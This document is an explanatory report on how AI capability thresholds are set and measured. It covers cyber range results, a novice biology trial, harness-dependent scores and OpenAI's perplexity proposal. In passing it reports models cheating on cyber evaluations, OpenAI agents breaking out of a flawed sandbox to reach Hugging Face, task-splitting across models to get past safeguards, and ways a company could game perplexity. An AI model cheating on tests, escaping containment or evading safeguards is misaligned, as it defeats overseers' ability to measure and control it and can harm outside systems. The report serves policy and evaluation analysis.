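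Some narrow tests have also become too easy to separate the best models. Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, but UC Today describes this as broadly comparable to GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, neither of which had finished the range The Last Ones. The best models also solve nearly all of AISI's six longest narrow tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. The later version of Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. On The Last Ones, however, Mythos Preview finished only six of its ten runs and GPT-5.5 only three of ten.

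### What the range leaves out

The Last Ones is easier than a real attack on a well-run company. Nobody is defending the network, there is no software to detect intruders, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts inside the network, and the designers made sure that a route to the database existed, which a real attacker can't count on. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but it can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

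The lack of defenders matters most when an attacker makes repeated attempts. In AISI's tests, a full run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so ten would cost about $850, very little for a criminal group. On the range, a model can fail nine times and still succeed on the tenth because the network resets. A real security team might notice the first failure, change the passwords and fix the flaw. The completion rate from ten independent runs is therefore a reasonable guide to an attacker's chance of success against a company that isn't watching its network, but it is probably much too high if the company is watching.

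RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluators need to add active defenders, although this would make tests much more complex and expensive. RAND also saw one AI model pick up where another had left off, which saved time and money. A company that only partly cleans up after a break-in could leave the next attacker with several steps already done, and tests that start every model from the beginning would miss this.

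In other ways, AISI's results understate what models can do, because success was still rising at the token limit and a better scaffold might have raised it further.

AISI has also tested models on a real system, asking several to look for mistakes in the setup of its own research platform. According to AISI, one model used less than £150 worth of tokens to find a five-step chain that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is better evidence about real networks than results from a range with a planted route, though the platform's owners were helping and nobody was trying to stop the model.

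Test results can also be wrong because a model cheats. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators need to read what a model did before counting a success.

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents worked together to reach real systems. A test that runs one agent at a time against a closed network would not measure that ability.

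### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Making a biological weapon also takes a chain of steps, but a person has to do many of them by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with this kind of work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

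Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and an equipped laboratory but no instructions, and they had to work out which supplies they needed. The main question was whether they would complete the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
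|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but a difference of one person is almost no evidence of a real effect. A larger share of the AI group completed the cell task, and they finished it about six days sooner. The difference in completion rates was just short of statistical significance among all participants and was significant among those who attended regularly.

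Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 stages. For 21 of these stages, the share of people who reached the stage was larger in the AI group. AI seems to have helped people get started and get further, even though few in either group reached the end.

Because so few people finished, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 (more than twice as likely). They ran this analysis after seeing the data, so it's weaker evidence than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance.

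In the researchers' model, the estimated uplift for completing all the core tasks is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.42 would instead suggest that AI nearly triples the chance of completing them. But 1.42 is a prediction for a hypothetical new task, and AI did not help equally with all the real ones. The tasks also aren't independent, because a careful person tends to do well on all of them with or without AI.

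### What the trial can and cannot settle

The trial was too small for the success rates it found. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the 6.6% completion rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%.

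A very large effect is less likely. If AI had multiplied novices' success at a typical task by five, the combined analysis would probably have detected it, because the upper end of its interval is 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, though it does not rule out a smaller benefit.

The trial also can't show that the few who finished could have made a virus on their own. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants do the tasks separately instead of as one process. But someone with more than eight weeks, a trained partner or better AI tools might have done better than these participants. The trial also did not measure how much AI helps experts, who can more easily spot a wrong answer.

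Written tests gave a very different impression of the same generation of models. The Virology Capabilities Test asks difficult questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. In results published in 2025, OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, answered 43.8% correctly, about twice the 22.1% that expert virologists averaged on questions in their own specialities. LAB-Bench also tests skills such as understanding protocols and working with DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues had chosen their models partly for high scores on tests like these.

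There is a similar gap between writing a plan and carrying it out. In the study that CSIS cites, novices were much more likely to write a feasible protocol if they had AI. A person can copy a protocol from a screen, but the novices in Boston had to do the pipetting and keep their cells free of contamination themselves. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show how to do the physical steps.

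Some of the gap may come from how people used the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, so the models had no pictures of their dishes. But people who used AI more or uploaded more images did no better on the cell task, so extra use alone would probably not have closed the gap. The models also made mistakes on the DNA task, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. The AI group ordered its materials sooner but was no more likely to order the right ones. A better model could fix that problem without any change in the user's manual skill.

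No trial of this kind with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet, so nobody knows whether the result still holds. Newer evidence, such as Astra's score on OpenAI's written test of laboratory knowledge, mostly concerns work on a computer. In October 2026 AISI published tests of whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information. Such results are a reason to repeat the Boston trial, but they can't replace it, because the mid-2025 models had also done well on written tests.

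### Two scores for one model

A model's score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. The clearest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, though it doesn't test a dangerous skill. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, ran GPT-6 Astra on the games with two different scaffolds and published the results together.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

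| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 percentage points. Astra scored higher using the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than using the Standard harness at maximum effort. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

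In July 2026, OpenAI had reported a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

Scores from different harnesses are easy to confuse. When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

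ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because the Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. Someone setting a danger threshold would want to know both. If a rule applied at 80% on some dangerous skill, and a model's scores differed as much as Astra's did here, the choice of harness would determine whether the rule applied. The threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose avoids this problem by specifying which harness to use.

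AISI faces the same choice in its cyber tests. On most of its narrow tasks, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold so that it can compare new models with old ones. GPT-5.5 couldn't reliably solve one of the six longest tasks under that limit, but it solved the task every time without it. But without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can no longer estimate how long a task must be before they start to fail.

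## Arguments for setting AI thresholds on models or on deployed systems

GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same puzzle games because ARC Prize ran it in two different harnesses. Andy Arditi, an AI safety researcher, argues that every test result depends on the software around the model. A language model by itself only turns text into probabilities for the next token. To get an answer, a tester must add at least a prompt and a method for choosing tokens, so the test measures a system rather than the model alone.

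### A model's score as a maximum

Developers usually try many prompts and settings and publish the best result. Arditi therefore writes a model's reported score as

$$\phi_{\text{reported}}(m) \approx \max_{s \in S(m)} \phi(s)$$

where *m* is the model, *S(m)* is the set of all systems that use it, and *φ(s)* is the score of one such system. Suppose a model gets 50% on a maths test when it must answer at once, 75% when it can reason step by step, and 95% when it also has a calculator. Its reported score is 95%, although a customer using the first system would see 50%.

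On this account, a model crosses a threshold if someone could build at least one system with it that would score high enough. Testers can try only some of the possible systems, so their best result may be lower than the true maximum. That maximum also rises as engineers invent new scaffolds, so a model could cross a threshold a year after its release without any change to its weights.

The set of scaffolds also needs a boundary. If a scaffold could contain other models, a very weak model could pass a test by forwarding the questions to a stronger one. Arditi notes that evaluators restrict the set to suit their purpose, for example by banning calculators from a maths test. For a danger threshold, the natural choice is to include only systems that a plausible attacker could build with the money, tools and access they have.

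Someone with a model's weights can remove the filters and fine-tune the model, so publishing the weights lets people build many more systems from it, even though the model is unchanged. Much of the dispute over thresholds is about which systems to count. People who favour model thresholds want to count everything an attacker might build, while people who favour system thresholds want to judge the product that exists.

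Arditi thinks regulating systems makes more sense in principle than regulating models, because a model can't do damage until someone builds it into a system. But he leaves the question open and doubts that regulating systems is feasible, since companies release new applications every day and nobody could find them all, let alone test them.

### The case for models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Shakeel Hashim argued this in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, after DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025 without reporting any safety tests. He thought that V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but that some later model will be, and that its developer needs to find out before releasing it. His example was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse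 material, and copies still circulate although the original was withdrawn.

One can reply that publishing weights is a kind of deployment. A rule on deployed systems could treat it as the riskiest kind without restricting a strong model that runs behind a good filter. This works unless the weights are stolen, since the thief gets the model without the filter. A rule about protecting weights from theft therefore has to depend on what the model can do unfiltered.

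Another argument for setting thresholds on models is that other people can easily add the parts a model lacks, such as a network connection for a model that writes exploits. A system-level rule could require a new test after each such change, but that would mean many more tests. Suppose five developers each release four leading models a year, and 100,000 applications that use those models each change their tools once a month. Testing every model would take 20 assessments a year, and testing every changed application would take 1.2 million.

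The same numbers explain why legislators like to regulate the developer, a single company that they can easily find and that can retrain the model. But the developer often knows much less than its customers about how they use the model. A hospital, for example, knows whether a doctor checks the model's suggestions. And once a developer has published the weights, it can no longer control the model, so the argument for regulating developers is weakest for the models that worry Hashim most.

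Developers can also test a model before any product exists. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing an internal evaluation, so a rule that took effect at public release would have come too late. However, those agents were already part of a working system that OpenAI had not released, with tools, a flawed sandbox and a way to communicate with one another. The incident is a good reason to start regulating before release, but a rule on systems could do that too if it covered systems a company runs internally.

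### The case for systems

In a 2024 essay, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety is not a property of a model. Suppose someone asks a model for a friendly email that urges customers to click a link. The same text could be ordinary marketing or, if the link leads to a fake bank website, phishing, but the model isn't given the link's destination. A developer could stop the model from helping phishers only by stopping it from writing persuasive emails.

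Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, where more of the context is visible. An email provider can check the link, see that the sender has written to 50,000 strangers, and block the message whether a person or a model wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor still consider model testing useful as an early warning to the people who run these defences.

This argument is very convincing for phishing, where harmful and harmless text can be identical. It is less convincing for a complete chain of exploits against a popular browser, which has far fewer innocent uses, though it has some for defenders. The argument also depends on outside defences existing. Email filters have existed for decades. For biological weapons, one outside defence is for companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers' requests. The US government issued a framework for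 this screening in 2023, but CSIS reports that an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later.

A threshold on a model also affects people who would never misuse it. If crossing the threshold means a ban, an insurer that uses a strong model to count flooded cars would lose access because the same model can write exploits. If it means safeguards, as it did for Astra, the insurer may notice only that the model sometimes refuses to help with security code.

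Model thresholds can also miss dangerous combinations. In 2024 Erik Jones and colleagues showed that a weak model without safeguards can split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, which a stronger and well-guarded model then completes. Neither model would do the whole task by itself. Several narrow tools can combine in a similar way. Suppose an attacker has a 0.2 chance of succeeding at each of an attack's four independent steps, and each of four tools raises the chance at a different step to 0.9. Any one tool raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds from 0.0016 to 0.0072, while all four together raise it to about 0.66.

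| What the attacker uses | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| No tools | 0.0016 |
| Any one tool | 0.0072 |
| All four tools | 0.656 |

If a regulator tested each tool alone against a threshold of 0.1 for the whole attack, all four would pass easily.

A system-level rule might not do better, because the attacker builds the dangerous system in private, where regulators cannot test it. A component-level rule covering any tool that scores 0.9 on a single step would catch all four tools, but it would also restrict each tool for users without access to the others.

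A recent biology project is a legitimate example of such a combination. In August 2026, according to CSIS, researchers used specialised AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, of which 16 worked. Besides the models, they needed filtering software, DNA synthesis, a laboratory and considerable expertise. Testing the design models alone would have given little evidence of whether anyone could make a working virus.

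### Proposals in between

Several proposals use a test of the model to decide when closer scrutiny is needed and a judgement about the system to decide what to do. The EU's compute threshold and Code of Practice work roughly like this. This saves effort because regulators can ignore most models, but a model that the first test misses is never examined more closely. DeepSeek V3 was below the EU's compute threshold even though it outperformed a model well above it.

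Holden Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, proposed choosing "tripwire capabilities" by starting from a specific threat. If the fear is that a novice will make a biological weapon, the tripwire might be the ability to guide a novice through the work as well as an expert adviser could. Testers can't safely test that fully, but they can try to find an easier task that any model with the ability could do. A model that fails the easier task probably lacks the ability, and one that passes needs more study. A tripwire is still a threshold on the model, but it comes with an explanation of how the harm would happen, which people can dispute and revise.

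CSIS's ladders and gates emphasise the attacker more. CSIS wants US agencies to compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model. It also recommends aiming safeguards at the barrier that AI is weakening, which for a country with a civilian nuclear industry might be centrifuge design. But a company usually sells one model to everybody, so a finding that the model is safe in the hands of novices and dangerous in the hands of states is useful only if the company can tell its customers apart, as Anthropic tried to do when it gave Mythos 5 to selected partners.

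A risk threshold directly specifies how much harm is acceptable. In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, who work on AI governance, gave the example that a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. They considered this more principled than a capability threshold but much harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on the latter.

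Suppose a government will accept an extra 0.1 percentage points a year in the chance of some disaster, and 50 groups would attempt it. An AI model can then be allowed to raise each group's yearly chance of causing the disaster by about 0.002 points, and experts can try to work out which test score corresponds to that. If intelligence agencies later find 500 such groups, the limit per group falls to 0.0002 points, and the permitted score should fall too. A company that had recorded only the score would not know to lower it.

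A rule can also apply to one use of a model. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on more capable successors, according to Business Standard. The model's ability triggers the rule, but the rule restricts only the use that Anthropic thinks could make AI progress too fast to control.

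### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a shared measure of capability for the whole industry. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The essay proposes basing the thresholds on perplexity, "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations.

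The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had set it out eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of text, and that later techniques mostly make use of that intelligence. So a measure of how well the model predicts text should indicate how capable it can become.

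To measure perplexity, testers show the model a text it hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If these probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ for a text of *n* tokens, then

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

*L* is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, so it would be as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

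The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the levels at which OpenAI saw new abilities appear. The second column assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as developers usually do.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
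| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | Pachocki expects new abilities but doesn't know which |

Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that the last row is an extrapolation, not a suggested limit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start.

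Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. Developers can measure it during training, before anyone has built a product or a scaffold. It also improves when a company finds a more efficient way to train, which a limit on training compute would miss. And unlike almost every other test score, it doesn't depend on a choice of tools or prompts, so developers don't have to estimate the best score that any system built on the model could reach.

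That last advantage is also perplexity's main weakness. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki conceded problems with the measure, including that it doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that perplexity can't be used to predict what an agent will do "when handed an API key", which gives it access to an outside service. He would rather test in an isolated environment whether a model completes tasks and stays within its permissions.

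### Comparing laboratories

Pachocki also conceded that values are hard to compare between laboratories, which use different test texts and train on different data. Microsoft's AI chief made the same objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Comparison is also hard because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 225, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first has a log-perplexity of 0.90 and the second 1.125, a difference nearly three times the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

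Dividing the loss by the number of characters in the text would remove that distortion. Choosing the text is harder. Infocom reports that OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify its figures. An independent body could keep a secret test text and run every company's model on it. The body would have to replace the text regularly and make sure no developer had trained on it.

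### Gains that perplexity misses

The more serious concession is that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that in OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from reasoning and other later training. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress.

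In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a linear relationship between a model's score on a general capability index, its perplexity and its release date. Among models with the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved.

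If the same ratio held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. A year's progress would take about 23 months, or between 16 and 34 given the uncertainty in the estimate. Ivanov isn't sure the ratio would hold, because companies under a cap would move their researchers and chips to methods the cap didn't cover, and progress there might speed up. He adds that halving the speed could still be worthwhile.

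The later methods also apply to models that already exist. If a laboratory stopped training a model at the limit and spent two years improving its reasoning and scaffolds, the model would get steadily more dangerous while its official score stayed the same. A regulator would therefore need the "other evaluations" that OpenAI mentions, and would probably rely heavily on them.

### The floor and the incentive to cheat

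No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows where the floor is. If it were 0.60, going from 0.91 to 0.80 would remove about a third of the avoidable error, while going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. The second improvement is less than half as large in log-perplexity but may matter more. If regulators spaced their thresholds evenly, each one would allow a bigger jump in ability than the last.

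A company could also make its model score worse than its capabilities warrant. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. Because it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, whatever its capabilities. A company could more subtly make the model less confident in all its predictions while keeping them in the same order. This would raise its perplexity, and the company could reverse the change after the test. Companies have never had a reason to do this, because until now a lower perplexity has only been an advantage.

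### Who would enforce it

In practice, OpenAI's proposal falls between the two approaches. Perplexity, a property of the model, would determine when a company has to stop. Whether it could continue would depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what the model is doing. Pachocki's example of a sufficient milestone is a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning. Such a monitor is part of the system around the model, so a company could meet the condition without making the model weaker.

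The essay does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Altman called his proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a competing plan a few hours before the essay. He welcomed the perplexity measure but wants a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or deployment.

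### How far the arms-control comparison goes

Supporters of model thresholds sometimes compare a dangerous model to a nuclear warhead, which the Treaty of Tlatelolco bans even without a missile. In both cases, the missing part may be easy to add. But governments could ban warheads outright because warheads have almost no other use. A frontier model has millions of harmless users, which makes it more like chlorine, whose legality under the Chemical Weapons Convention depends on its owner's purpose. Purpose is harder to infer for a model, because a few hundred requests could come from a student or an intruder, whereas an unusually large stock of chlorine is a clue.

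Training compute and perplexity look more like kilograms of uranium, since all three are measured as proxies for danger. The nuclear figures have a better foundation because physicists can calculate how much uranium-235 an explosion requires, and the answer doesn't change from year to year. Nobody has a theory that links a log-perplexity of 0.70 to a particular kind of harm, and OpenAI learned what its models could do at each level only by training them. A stored model also becomes more capable when someone writes a better scaffold for it, whereas uranium doesn't become more enriched in storage.

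The comparison with nuclear material fails most clearly on copying. Nuclear inspectors rely on the fact that uranium can't be in two places at once. If a plant received 100 kg and can account for only 90, 10 kg is missing. But someone who steals a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector who checks the company's computers afterwards will find nothing missing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An ordinary fast connection of one gigabit per second can send it abroad in a little over two hours.

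Treaties can also reduce an arsenal. Under the INF Treaty, each side could watch the other destroy its missiles. But once thousands of people have downloaded a model, governments that agree to eliminate it cannot verify that every copy is gone.

The comparison works much better before release. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large building with an enormous electricity supply, which is about as hard to hide as an enrichment plant. Inspectors could count the chips, but they would need the company's cooperation to check how it was using them, just as inspectors in Iran needed access to count the uranium. This favours rules that apply during training and before publication, while there is only one set of weights to protect.

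Warning time depends on the type of harm. After its breakout time, Iran would probably still have needed months to build a bomb, giving other governments time to react. For a cyberattack with a downloaded model, the equivalent delay may be the day or two someone needs to remove its refusals and connect tools. A biological attack would still require a laboratory, materials and skilled people, so regulators would have more time and more places to intervene. A threshold on the model alone therefore makes more sense for cyberattacks by anyone who can get the weights, while in biology a government can also restrict equipment and DNA.
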